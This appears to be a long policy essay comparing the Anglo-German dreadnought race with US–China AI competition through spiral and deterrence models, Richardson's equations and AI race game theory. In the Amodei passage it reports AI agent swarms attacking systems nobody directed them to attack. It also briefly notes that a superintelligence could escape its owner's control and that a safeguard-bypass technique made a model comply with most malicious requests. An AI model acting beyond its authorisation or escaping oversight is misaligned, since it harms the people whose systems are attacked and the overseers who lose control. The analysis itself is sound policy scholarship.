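The companies' race also affects relations between the countries. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it gave more than 50 large organisations access so that they could repair their software. Ferguson thinks this was partly a show of strength aimed at Anthropic's competitors. But the model could also find ways to take control of the servers that run much of the internet, and he expected China to lack an equivalent for at least six months. Xi could reasonably see the model as preparation for an American cyberattack, even though a private company had built it.

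Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) reports that more governments now see dependence on foreign AI as a danger and want to strengthen their own AI industries. Closer ties between AI companies and militaries have begun to add to that concern.

Ferguson hopes that an arms control agreement between Washington and Beijing would also reduce the pressure on the companies. Such an agreement would remove one of their best arguments against regulation, but they would still compete for customers. He seems to recognise this, because he also calls for a binding agreement among the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

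Before 1914, an agreement between Britain and Germany to build fewer battleships would have been enough to slow the naval race. Vickers and its rivals competed for the navy's orders, but they could not add a ship to its programme. If Washington and Beijing agreed to slow AI development, they would also have to make their companies comply.

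## Spiral or deterrence: two explanations of why the rivals kept building

Britain and Germany could both have saved a great deal of money by building fewer battleships. They may have kept building because each feared what the other would do if it stopped, or because Germany wanted something it could get only by building and Britain had to resist. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, compared these explanations in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), calling them the spiral model and the deterrence model. A similar disagreement now divides people who want the United States to outpace China in AI from people who think the attempt would be the main danger.

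### Jervis's two models

The spiral model begins with the security dilemma, in which what one state does to be safer makes another less safe. A battleship that protects British food imports can also blockade German ports. Germany responds with ships of its own, Britain builds more, and both countries end up poorer and more frightened. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician, put this mutual reaction into equations. Jervis later added that leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful tend to assume that the rival knows it too, so they interpret the rival's build-up as a sign of aggression rather than fear.

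In the deterrence model, the rival wants gains as well as safety. It keeps pushing until it meets firm resistance, and it takes a concession as a sign that more will follow. People who favour this model usually have Hitler in mind, whereas the standard example of a spiral is the lead-up to war in 1914.

Payoff tables make the difference clearer. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the numbers below for a race to superintelligence, where a higher number is a better result. The paper calls this situation a trust dilemma, and it matches the spiral model.

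| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | Leader 10, rival 10 | Leader 0, rival 2 |
| Leader arms | Leader 2, rival 0 | Leader 1, rival 1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back. But if one side arms, the other gets a payoff of 1 by arming and 0 by holding back, so it arms as well. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are both stable, because neither side can gain by changing course alone. The remedy is reassurance, for example through inspections or promises that would hurt whoever broke them.

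For the deterrence model, only the rival's numbers need to change.

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | Leader 10, rival 5 | Leader 0, rival 10 |
| Leader arms | Leader 2, rival 0 | Leader 1, rival 1 |

Now the rival does better by arming, whatever the leader does, so the leader should arm too. To make the rival stop, the leader has to change the rival's payoffs. It could outbuild the rival so heavily that the rival would lose more than it gained by building ships. If the rival's payoff when both arm fell from 1 to −1, the rival would do better to give up.

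If the leader misjudges the rival, either policy backfires, because firmness makes a frightened rival arm and restraint rewards an ambitious one. The leader cannot see what the rival wants, and cannot infer it from the fact that both countries are arming, since that fits both the spiral and deterrence models.

The leader must therefore decide how much trust is enough. Let *p* be the chance that the rival will hold back. In both tables, holding back gives the leader 10*p* on average, while arming gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. But if the leader got −80 instead of 0 for holding back while the rival armed, *p* would have to be above 91%. Two governments could agree about a rival's likely behaviour and still choose opposite policies if one had more to lose. Grey made this kind of argument in 1909 when he said that Britain had more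 to lose than Germany.

### Evidence for deterrence

The best evidence for the deterrence model is Tirpitz's original plan to put pressure on Britain. Germany adopted it in 1898 and 1900, years before German shipbuilding became a main influence on British programmes. The plan also would work only if Britain could not or would not keep up, so British restraint would have helped it succeed.

Britain did show some restraint. The Conservative government that left office in December 1905 had planned to order four large armoured ships a year. The Liberals who replaced it wanted money for social reform and hoped to encourage arms limits at the Hague peace conference of 1907. Their programmes for 1906, 1907 and 1908 contained three, three and two ships, a total of eight, which matches the figure McKenna later gave Parliament for British ships over three years.

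Germany refused to discuss arms limits at The Hague. In November 1907 its government published the bill that became the Navy Law of 1908, which shortened the service life of a battleship from 25 years to 20. Ships therefore had to be replaced sooner, and the building rate rose from three large ships a year to four. Britain made its deepest cut, to two ships, while the Reichstag was still considering the bill, but the Reichstag passed it anyway.

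Under the spiral model, British cuts should have made Germany less afraid and slowed its building. Germany instead built faster, but this was not a clean test of the model. Britain had cut its orders but kept its lead in finished ships. It had also settled its colonial disputes with Russia in August 1907, three months before Germany published the bill. That agreement gave Germans a new reason for alarm at the same time as the cuts gave them a reason for reassurance.

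### Evidence for a spiral

The agreement with Russia followed a similar one with France in 1904. Neither obliged Britain to fight Germany, but many Germans believed Britain was organising their encirclement.

The Germans had some grounds for fearing a surprise attack. In February 1905 Arthur Lee, a junior minister at the Admiralty, said in a speech that the Royal Navy would strike before the enemy had read in the newspapers that war had begun. Fisher privately suggested to King Edward VII that the navy destroy the German fleet in harbour, but the king rejected the idea. The government never adopted such a plan, but the Germans could not be sure of that. Some in Britain, meanwhile, wrongly believed that Germany was building ships in secret.

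Fear of attack explains why Germany was reluctant to slow down once it had started building, but it does not explain well why Germany started, because the ships Germans feared losing were the ones Tirpitz had built to put pressure on Britain.

Britain's aims do not fit the first payoff table well either. Bönker writes that the British wanted an arms agreement mainly to reduce the cost of keeping a clear superiority. Mutual restraint on those terms meant permanent inferiority at sea for Germany, with its overseas trade vulnerable to Britain in any war. Even two governments that wanted only safety would have struggled to agree to that.

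### Why a mixed reading is possible

According to Bönker, historians of German policy still stress how seriously Germany challenged British naval power, while many historians of the Royal Navy now play down the race and the wider antagonism. Neither view offers much support for a pure spiral explanation. If Britain was thinking mainly of France and Russia until after 1906, mutual fear between Britain and Germany cannot have driven the first years of the race.

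The deterrence model better explains how the race began, and the spiral model helps explain why it became so intense from 1908. The deterrence model also fits Tirpitz, who wanted the fleet whatever Britain did and could block any agreement to limit it. The spiral model fits the successive chancellors and most German civilian diplomats, who wanted better relations with Britain. A British concession might have strengthened them, or it might have let Tirpitz claim that his fleet was working.

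Prestige complicates both explanations. Bönker describes how ship launches and fleet reviews became public displays of national power, and how political parties treated a first-rate navy as the mark of a strong nation. A government that builds ships for prestige may not respond to reassurance or threats. British firmness after 1909 persuaded a growing number of Germans that the race was not worth the money. But the navy's leaders struggled to admit defeat until the war began, so firmness mainly persuaded people who had wanted the fleet less.

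### The case for outpacing China

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a detailed case for outpacing China. He argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it first a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. His example was the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. It could perhaps be decisive even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors might find the submarines that carry them.

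Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should assume an all-out Chinese effort because losing would be so bad, though he did not claim to know what the Chinese Communist Party intended. Grey reasoned the same way about battleships, and both arguments depend heavily on a guess about how bad losing would be.

His argument about safety is stronger. A country two years ahead could spend six months checking that its systems were under control, but a country two months ahead would be afraid to stop. He thought a treaty could not solve this because each side would be tempted to break it and would expect the other to do the same.

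Anthropic made a more moderate case in its May 2026 policy paper, which describes a continuing contest for advantage with no finish line. The paper says stricter controls on chips and distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It warns that in a close race companies would release models without proper precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also argues that China is a poor candidate to lead. In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

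Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, combines firmness toward China with restraint at home. He wants to slow the growth of AI capabilities because AI now speeds up its own development and because swarms of AI agents have attacked computer systems that nobody told them to attack. Companies would first admit independent evaluators. Democratic countries would then agree on limits and finally seek agreement with authoritarian governments. But he says that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese ones (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). He fears that if they slowed more, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

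Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. But with a lead of only four to nine months, American companies could not slow down by a year under his rule unless the lead grew or China slowed down too. His requests for tighter chip controls and for talks with Beijing are therefore consistent. He repeats both in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also rejects a pause.

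In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", according to an article on the Office of Senator Banks website (2026). This is the reasoning of the deterrence model. It is hard to test because China has been behind throughout and may also want talks out of concern about accidents.

### The case that racing creates the danger

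Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage. They argue that if China believed an American project would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have a reason to sabotage or attack the data centres first. This danger would not arise if China did not understand the stakes, but then China would not be racing. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but the power use and supply chains would probably reveal it. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

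They add that a system able to defeat great powers would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and that a race leaves less time to prevent this. Even a controllable system would give enormous power to the few people in charge of it, which could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

Their strongest argument is that an agreement could make restraint the safer choice without either government becoming less selfish. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, with results just as bad for them. They would build it, although they would prefer that nobody did. If an agreement with inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, they would be safer not building it.

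In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner of a race to AGI could dominate the losers. They also argue that racing would make nuclear relations less stable and safety research less effective. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, so they do not rely on the spiral model alone.

The two papers are more persuasive together. If superintelligence would bring domination, a rival has reason to attack before anyone finishes it, and if it would not, winning is worth much less. This argument leaves out advantages that are large but not decisive, such as better tools for cyberattack, and Anthropic's paper is mostly about these. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Governments may find it hard to separate the two goals, because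 the same chips and data centres serve both.

A general lead can still alarm a rival. Bauschard (2026) agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States should keep strong AI capabilities for its defence, but warns that an overwhelming lead could make Beijing think its chance to act is running out.

China's response to Amodei's September essay gives some support to this worry. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony ...". The ministry treated an executive's personal essay as American policy and his proposal to slow down as a threat. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Britain's wish for cheaper naval superiority must have looked much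 the same to Berlin. But Beijing also has an interest in discrediting chip controls, so its public anger is weak evidence of real fear.

### What China is racing for

The choice between the spiral and deterrence models depends heavily on whether China is racing for superintelligence or mainly wants economic benefits and independence from foreign suppliers. Its official plans concentrate on using AI throughout industry, which favours the economic explanation. Kyle Chan told a House of Representatives committee that Chinese laboratories were working to make AI models cheaper to run, and that China wanted to produce nearly every part of the chip supply chain itself. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes the laboratories in almost the same words, so the two sources should count as one piece of evidence.

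China's emphasis on cheap models is weak evidence that it does not want superintelligence. Both texts attribute the emphasis to a shortage of chips and capital, and a shortage of chips would force even a country that badly wanted superintelligence to economise. In CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, a Tencent executive calls limited computing resources his company's most severe problem. Inferring that China lacks the intent because it does not yet have the means would be the reverse of the Admiralty's mistake in 1909, when it inferred from Germany's capacity to build more dreadnoughts that Germany intended to build them.

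The heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. These purchases give the United States good reason to prepare its defences, but they are not evidence of a Chinese project to build superintelligence, since the American military buys commercial models too.

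Even the word "superintelligence" can mislead. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides would use the term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), refers only to artificial intelligence. The term was Trump's preference, and its use is not evidence of what China is building.

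American aims are not clear either. According to Axios, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said in 2025 that he measured success against China by market share, which is a reason to sell China more. But Amodei wants to withhold chips from China. A Chinese analyst could find evidence in Washington that the United States is competing for trade or that it is attempting domination.

The Chinese government appears to care more about using AI in the economy and becoming self-reliant than about racing to superintelligence, though some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that China is already racing all-out, but not to predict what Beijing would do with ten times as many chips.

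### Actions that would tell the models apart

An action is informative only if a racing government would be much more or less likely to take it than a non-racing one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that China is racing. If a racing China would join a dialogue on AI with 80% probability and a non-racing China with 90%, joining lowers the estimate only to 47%. If a racing China would refuse advanced American chips with 20% probability and a non-racing China with 60%, a refusal lowers the estimate from 50% to 25%.

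The September agreement reveals less about intentions than the actions in the table, which would be harder to fake. It includes a channel for reporting AI incidents, but Berkowitz notes that nobody has made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Xi also said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), but a leader could say this whatever his intentions.

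| What to watch | Fits the spiral model better | Fits the deterrence model better |
|---|---|---|
| How Beijing uses scarce chips | It leaves them with many companies and industries | It gathers them for one secret training project |
| How China responds to a confirmed American slowdown | Its developers slow down or admit inspectors | Its developers speed up |
| What limits Washington will accept | Limits that also bind American laboratories | Only limits that preserve its lead |
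| How Washington uses unreleased models | Mainly to repair software | To prepare attacks on Chinese systems |

China's response to an American slowdown would be the most revealing, because it would repeat the test that Britain made by accident when it slowed its own building between 1906 and 1908. But the United States would have to avoid other threatening moves at the same time. If it tightened its chip controls in the same month, a faster Chinese programme could reflect either ambition or fear, as Germany's could after Britain's agreement with Russia.

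## Richardson's equations for an arms race

A country that builds weapons faster after its rival does may be acting out of fear, or it may have wanted the weapons anyway. Lewis Fry Richardson wrote a pair of equations with a separate term for each motive, so we can work out when fear alone would keep a race going. According to *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020), he was a Quaker physicist known for his mathematical work on weather. He began the work on arms races while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War, but it became widely known only in 1960, seven years after his death, with the book *Arms and Insecurity*.

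### Fear, cost and grievance

Let *x* be one country's arms and *y* its rival's. Richardson's equations give the rate at which each changes over time *t*:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

The term *ky* is the first country's reaction to its rival. If *k* is 0.2, the country adds 0.2 units a year for every unit the rival has. The term *αx* is the restraint from the cost of its own arms, which grows with the stock. The constant *g* is a standing grievance or ambition, which adds the same amount each year whatever the rival does. It is negative if the country is content. The constants *l*, *β* and *h* are the rival's equivalents of *k*, *α* and *g*.

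In the naval race, *h* includes Tirpitz's wish for a fleet that could put pressure on Britain, because he wanted one regardless of what Britain built. Britain's alarm at German shipbuilding is part of *k*. *h* was large according to the deterrence model, while *k* and *l* were large according to the spiral model.

### The balance point

Arms stop changing when both rates are zero, so that *αx* = *ky* + *g* and *βy* = *lx* + *h*. The second equation gives *y* = (*lx* + *h*)/*β*. Putting this into the first and multiplying by *β* gives *αβx* = *klx* + *kh* + *βg*, and therefore

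*x* = (*βg* + *kh*)/(*αβ* − *kl*)

*y* = (*αh* + *lg*)/(*αβ* − *kl*)

The countries may not move towards this point. If the rival acquires one extra unit, the first country's preferred level rises by *k*/*α*, and the rival's preferred level then rises by *l*/*β* for each of those units. After a full round, the rival wants another *kl*/*αβ* units. The increases shrink with each round and die out if that fraction is below one, but grow if it is above one. The balance is therefore stable when *αβ* is greater than *kl*.

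A nervous country and a calm one can reach a stable balance, because the condition depends only on the product of *k* and *l*. If *α* and *β* are both 0.2, *αβ* is 0.04. If *k* is 0.9 and *l* is 0.04, *kl* is 0.036, which is less than *αβ*, so the balance is stable.

The same condition shows when two countries' aims are incompatible. Smith points out that *α* could represent the speed at which a country moves towards the level of arms it wants, rather than cost. On that reading, *k*/*α* is the number of ships it wants for each ship its rival has. Suppose Germany wanted two ships for every three British ones, as Tirpitz planned, and Britain wanted two for every German one. The product of 2/3 and 2 is 4/3, so each time one country built enough ships to satisfy itself, the other would want more. If Britain had wanted only three ships for every two German ones, the product would have been exactly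 one, and both could have stopped at that ratio.

### A race that settles and one that does not

In the first case, let *k* = *l* = 0.2, *α* = *β* = 0.5 and *g* = *h* = 30. The balance is stable because *αβ*, which is 0.25, is greater than *kl*, which is 0.04. Each country settles at (0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 30)/(0.25 − 0.04), which is 21/0.21, or 100.

In the second case the grievances are the same, but *k* = *l* = 0.9 and *α* = *β* = 0.2. Now *kl* is 0.81 and *αβ* only 0.04. The formula puts the balance at about −43 for each country, and countries that start from zero move away from it. Adding the two equations gives

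d(*x* + *y*)/d*t* = 0.7(*x* + *y*) + 60

As the stocks grow, the 60 matters less, and total arms eventually grow at 70% a year. This growth compounds continuously, so the total then roughly doubles each year.

| Years from zero | Each country's arms, first case | Each country's arms, second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 43 |
| 2 | 45 | 131 |
| 3 | 59 | 307 |
| 5 | 78 | 1,376 |
| 10 | 95 | About 47,000 |

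No country could sustain the growth in the last column. Richardson thought such growth could lead to war, though Smith notes that in principle it could lead to bankruptcy instead.

Disarmament alone would not end either race. If both countries destroyed all their weapons, each would begin to rearm at 30 units a year because of its grievance. In the second case, once the stocks were large, an agreement to halve them would set the race back about a year.

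### Racing without a grievance

Two countries can race even if both are content. If *k* = *l* = 0.9 and *α* = *β* = 0.2 as before, but *g* and *h* are −35, the balance is at 50 for each country and is unstable. If both start at 49, their arms fall to about 17 in five years, and if both start at 51, they rise to about 83, because the distance from 50 doubles every year.

In that situation a modest joint cut could end the race if it took both countries below 50. But an observer who saw only the rising stocks might conclude that one country was aggressive. Richardson believed that people often mistook defensiveness for aggression in this way, according to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, lecture notes from Florida State University.

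Richardson also tried a version in which each country reacts to the difference between the two stocks, with *K*(*y* − *x*) in place of *ky*, so a country becomes less worried as it catches up. This version always settles into a stable balance, because the product of the two restraints, (*α* + *K*)(*β* + *L*), is always larger than *KL*. Since arms races do happen, he concluded that this version was not an adequate description, though he was sure that such rivalry has some effect.

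### The budgets of 1909 to 1913

Richardson tested his equations on the defence budgets of two alliances, France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He left out Britain and counted armies as well as navies, so this was not a test of the Anglo-German naval race. The lecture notes reproduce his figures for each country. The table adds them up, in millions of pounds.

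| Year | France and Russia | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Total | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 | |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 | 5.6 |
| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 | 10.1 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 | 23.8 |
| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 | 50.3 |

The alliances were of similar size, so Richardson assumed that *k* equalled *l* and that *α* equalled *β*. Adding the equations then predicts that the yearly increase in total spending, plotted against the total itself, will form a straight line with a slope of *k* − *α*. For each pair of years he plotted the increase against the average of the two totals, which gave him four points. The best line through them is approximately

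increase = 0.73 × (total − 195)

The slope of 0.73 means *k* was larger than *α*, so the balance was unstable. Total spending rose by only 45% in four years, far less than in the second case above, because only the amount over £195 million grew rapidly. That amount roughly doubled each year, from about £4 million in 1909 to £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and finally £94 million.

In the original equations, total arms have a positive threshold only if *g* + *h* is negative, meaning that the two sides are on balance content. *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (Richardson, 1938), a letter to *Nature*, redefined *x* as threats minus co-operation, counting trade, travel and correspondence as co-operation. The threshold can then be positive even when both sides have grievances. Richardson took the threshold, £195 million, as the amount of defence spending that good will between the alliances could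 just cover. They spent £199 million in 1909, and so, in his account, the race began. But good will and grievance cannot be separated using the line, because the threshold depends on both. The 1909 total was also only about 2% above the threshold, which is a narrow basis for explaining how the race started.

Richardson was surprised by how well the line fitted and looked for a mistake, but found none. He concluded that foreign politics at the time had "a rather machine-like quality" (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point*, 2016).

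### What the fit can prove

A line through the first three points alone predicts an increase of £51 million for the last year, close to the actual £50.3 million, so the fit does not depend on one unusual year. But four points are very few. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, warns that a model with almost as many variables as observations should be expected to fit closely. With six observations and four explanatory variables, for example, a model must account for more than 99% of the variation to pass the usual test of significance. Richardson's line has only one explanatory variable and would pass such a test, so chance is not the main difficulty.

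The larger difficulty is that the line would look the same if neither alliance reacted to the other. Suppose each alliance had a base level of spending and every year raised its spending by 73% of the amount above that base. The total would then follow Richardson's line exactly, even with *k* and *l* both zero. Smith says more generally that rapid growth on both sides can come from arms industries and their political allies at home, or from a threat that both sides see in a third country.

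Adding the two alliances together hides the evidence that could settle the matter. Under Richardson's assumptions, one can also subtract the second equation from the first:

d(*x* − *y*)/d*t* = −(*k* + *α*)(*x* − *y*) + *g* − *h*

Richardson's equations also predict a straight-line relationship between the gap in spending and its yearly change, but this line should fall, because a wider gap should produce more pressure to close it. From 1909 to 1913, the actual gap was £31.4 million, £34.0 million, £40.7 million, £51.3 million and £44.4 million. It widened faster each year until 1912, then narrowed. A straight line accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the yearly changes in the gap, compared with over 99% for the total.

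The model might fit better with different coefficients for each alliance, but that would mean estimating six numbers from eight yearly changes, four for each alliance. Rattinger holds that the pre-war data disconfirm Richardson's two-nation model.

The last point also has little to do with battleships. Germany alone accounted for £27 million of the £50 million increase in 1913, the year it greatly enlarged its army. Richardson's curve was steepest then, although the naval race was already easing. Maurer (1992), in *The Anglo-German Naval Rivalry and Informal Arms Control, 1912-1914*, finds that after 1912 leaders in both Britain and Germany saw an advantage in restraint, provided the other side also held back.

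Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He did not think they made war inevitable, and he acknowledged that some wars had begun without an arms race. The coefficients stand for habits of reaction, which a government can change. In the British cabinet of 1909, Lloyd George and Churchill in effect argued for a smaller *k*.

### Tests on navies

Counting ships avoids some of the problems of comparing budgets, such as the choice of exchange rate. Stoll (1992), in *Steaming in the Dark?*, modelled the size of the British navy from 1860 to 1913. He assumed that decision makers followed simple rules and looked mainly at their rivals' existing weapons, and he found that models based on these assumptions could be highly accurate. Britain had such a rule for part of the period, the two-power standard, which required its fleet to equal the next two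 largest combined.

Stoll's result is better evidence of a reaction than Richardson's line, because it concerns one country's response to others' weapons. But only eight of the 54 years he studied were dreadnought years, and for most of the rest Britain's main naval rivals were France and Russia. A British reaction also does not show that there was a spiral. If Britain reacted to Germany while Germany followed its own plan, *k* was large and *l* was small, and the balance could still have been stable.

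Bolks and Stoll (2000), in *The Arms Acquisition Process*, extended the approach to the capital ships of all the major powers from 1860 to 1986. They included domestic influences and the general level of threat as well as rivals' fleets, and judged that the approach as a whole had "a good deal of validity". Lambelet (1975), in *A Numerical Model of the Anglo-German Dreadnought Race*, applied a model to the race itself. Rattinger describes a common difficulty in Lambelet's earlier work on the Middle East. The model fitted impressively, but its explanatory variables rose and fell together, so many of their separate effects were not statistically significant.

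Studies of total military spending also find responses to foreign threats. In *From the great illusion to the Great War*, Eloranta (2007) concluded that the 16 countries he studied from 1870 to 1913 reacted to both likely enemies and potential allies. British and American restraint encouraged others to spend more. The *ky* term predicts the opposite for rivals, but the finding is consistent with allies having to make up for a partner's low spending. RAND (2001) compared Germany, France, Russia, Japan and the United States, and its results suggest that foreign threats may have mattered more than economic growth.

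Koyama, Rahman and Sng (2017) used yearly records of more than two dozen navies from 1886 to 1913. Their preliminary draft, *Sea Power*, suggests that the growing importance of overseas trade contributed to naval races around the world. If British and German trade were both growing, both countries had more to protect at sea, and their fleets could have expanded together even without much mutual fear.

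On balance, the statistical evidence suggests that rivalry explains the size of the British navy better than domestic budgets do. It does not show the same for Germany, and it does not measure how much each cause contributed to the dreadnought race. Budgets probably mattered more in Germany, where revenue was scarcer than shipyard capacity. Richardson's equations represent this constraint as a high *β*.

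The equations have a poorer record for arms races in general. Smith reports that most surveys find limited evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to be an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. He adds that researchers have wide freedom to choose measures, periods and lags, and can keep searching until the results confirm what they already believed.

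### Late, lopsided and mistaken reactions

In Richardson's model, a cut by one side lowers the other side's rate of building. Rattinger proposes a version in which countries respond to increases but ignore decreases. Germany raised its building rate from 1906 to 1908 while Britain was ordering fewer ships, which fits Rattinger's version better.

In another version of Richardson's model, countries react to the arms they expect a rival to have. Each year they revise that expectation part of the way towards what the rival actually had. In 1909 Britain was reacting to a forecast that Germany would have 17 dreadnoughts in 1912, when it would actually have ten. A government that gave equal weight to its old forecast and the new count would next expect 13.5. It would therefore keep building in response to an overestimate, though the overestimate would shrink each year.

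Ships also took years to build. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) credits a researcher named Hill with probably being the first to add a time lag to Richardson's equations. In the second case above, suppose each country reacts to its rival's arms as they stood *T* years earlier. The long-run growth rate *r* must then satisfy

*r* + *α* = *k* × e^(−*rT*)

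With no delay, *r* is 0.7 and arms double in about a year. With a delay of three years, roughly the time it took to build a German battleship, *r* falls to 0.24 and doubling takes almost three years. With a delay of three months, doubling takes 1.2 years. A longer delay slows the race and gives governments more time to stop and think, but it does not change whether arms grow without limit, because *r* is above zero only if *k* is greater than *α*, whatever *T* is.

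### What *x* would be for AI

No one appears to have published an attempt to fit the equations to data on AI spending, compute or capability. An analyst would first have to choose what to measure, and each of these options would cause problems.

Spending is the closest measure to the one Richardson used. But American companies spend mainly to compete with one another for customers, so their budgets could grow quickly even if *k* were zero, and Chinese budgets could grow for similar reasons. An analyst might then mistake two rising curves for a reaction to each other's spending. Spending also measures only what a country puts in, and two developers can spend the same amount and get very different models.

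Compute is easier to interpret because *α* has a physical meaning. If chips remain useful for frontier training for about four years, a country loses roughly a quarter of a steady stock each year, which would put *α* near 0.25 before counting any other cost. The reaction coefficient *l* is harder to measure. Huawei cannot make more chips until it has more memory, so an estimate close to zero might only reflect that shortage. Richardson's equations also omit the effect of American export controls, which let one side directly slow the other's growth.

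Governments ultimately care about capability, but distillation would distort the estimate, because Chinese gains from copying American models would produce a positive *l* even if fear played no part. The choice of scale also matters, because a relationship that is linear in index points will generally be curved if the analyst measures the same progress in months.

A better test would look for a change on one side that was unrelated to the other, and see whether the other responded. Delays to American data centres caused by local opposition might be one such change. If Chinese developers spent less after these delays and nothing else had changed, that would be some evidence that they were reacting to American compute. The analyst would still have to rule out an ordinary business reason, such as less pressure from American competitors.

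The number of competitors also matters. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if each pair would be stable alone. Suppose each country has an *α* of 0.5 and reacts to each rival with a *k* of 0.3. Any two would reach stable levels of arms, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. With three, each country reacts to two rivals, so its total reaction is 0.6, which is more than 0.5, and arms grow without limit. Several AI companies that respond moderately to one another could produce a runaway race in the same way.

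AI might also weaken the restraint term. Richardson assumed that a larger stock slows further growth, whereas AI that helps to develop better AI has the opposite effect. If that effect outweighed the costs, *α* would become negative, and capability would grow ever faster even without a rival. Reassuring a rival would then not be enough to stop the growth. Smith describes a similar argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, who held that military technologies with increasing returns, where each addition brings more than the last, should mean the end of Richardson's approach.

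### Models of an AI race

Most formal models of AI competition come from game theory. In these models, unlike in Richardson's equations, each competitor chooses the action that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do.

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

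The trade-off is easiest to see when two teams know each other's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by *D* and chooses safety *s*. If the follower accepts defeat, its average payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. To win, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − *D*. It will accept defeat only if *s* − *D* is at most (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* is at most *D*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D* is at least *e*.

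| Leader's advantage (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

The paper's main result is that extra teams and extra enmity can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. It also reports, as a surprising result, that information can increase the danger. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety, whereas one that does not know may be more careful. This seems to conflict with Grey's hope that exchanging shipbuilding figures would calm the naval race, but Britain had overestimated German shipbuilding, so accurate figures would have been reassuring. The teams in the model make no such mistake, and they may learn that the race is close.

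The model also supports part of the case for a large American lead, since a larger *D* leaves more room for safety. But it takes the lead as given and omits the possibility that a rival will attack before the leader finishes, which is the danger Katzke and Futerman stress.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that research by any AI company adds to a risk of disaster that all of them share, so they may all gain from slowing down together. It also assumes that a company's internal progress becomes visible, and starts to bring profit and risk, only after a lag. The longer the lag, the larger the lead a company can build before its rivals notice, and the more it gains by breaking an agreement to slow down. If cheating gains a company one month of progress for every month it goes unseen, a six-month lag gives it three times the lead of a two-month lag. Delay slows the race in Richardson's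 equations, but here it makes restraint harder to sustain. Unreleased models are therefore a problem for any joint slowdown.

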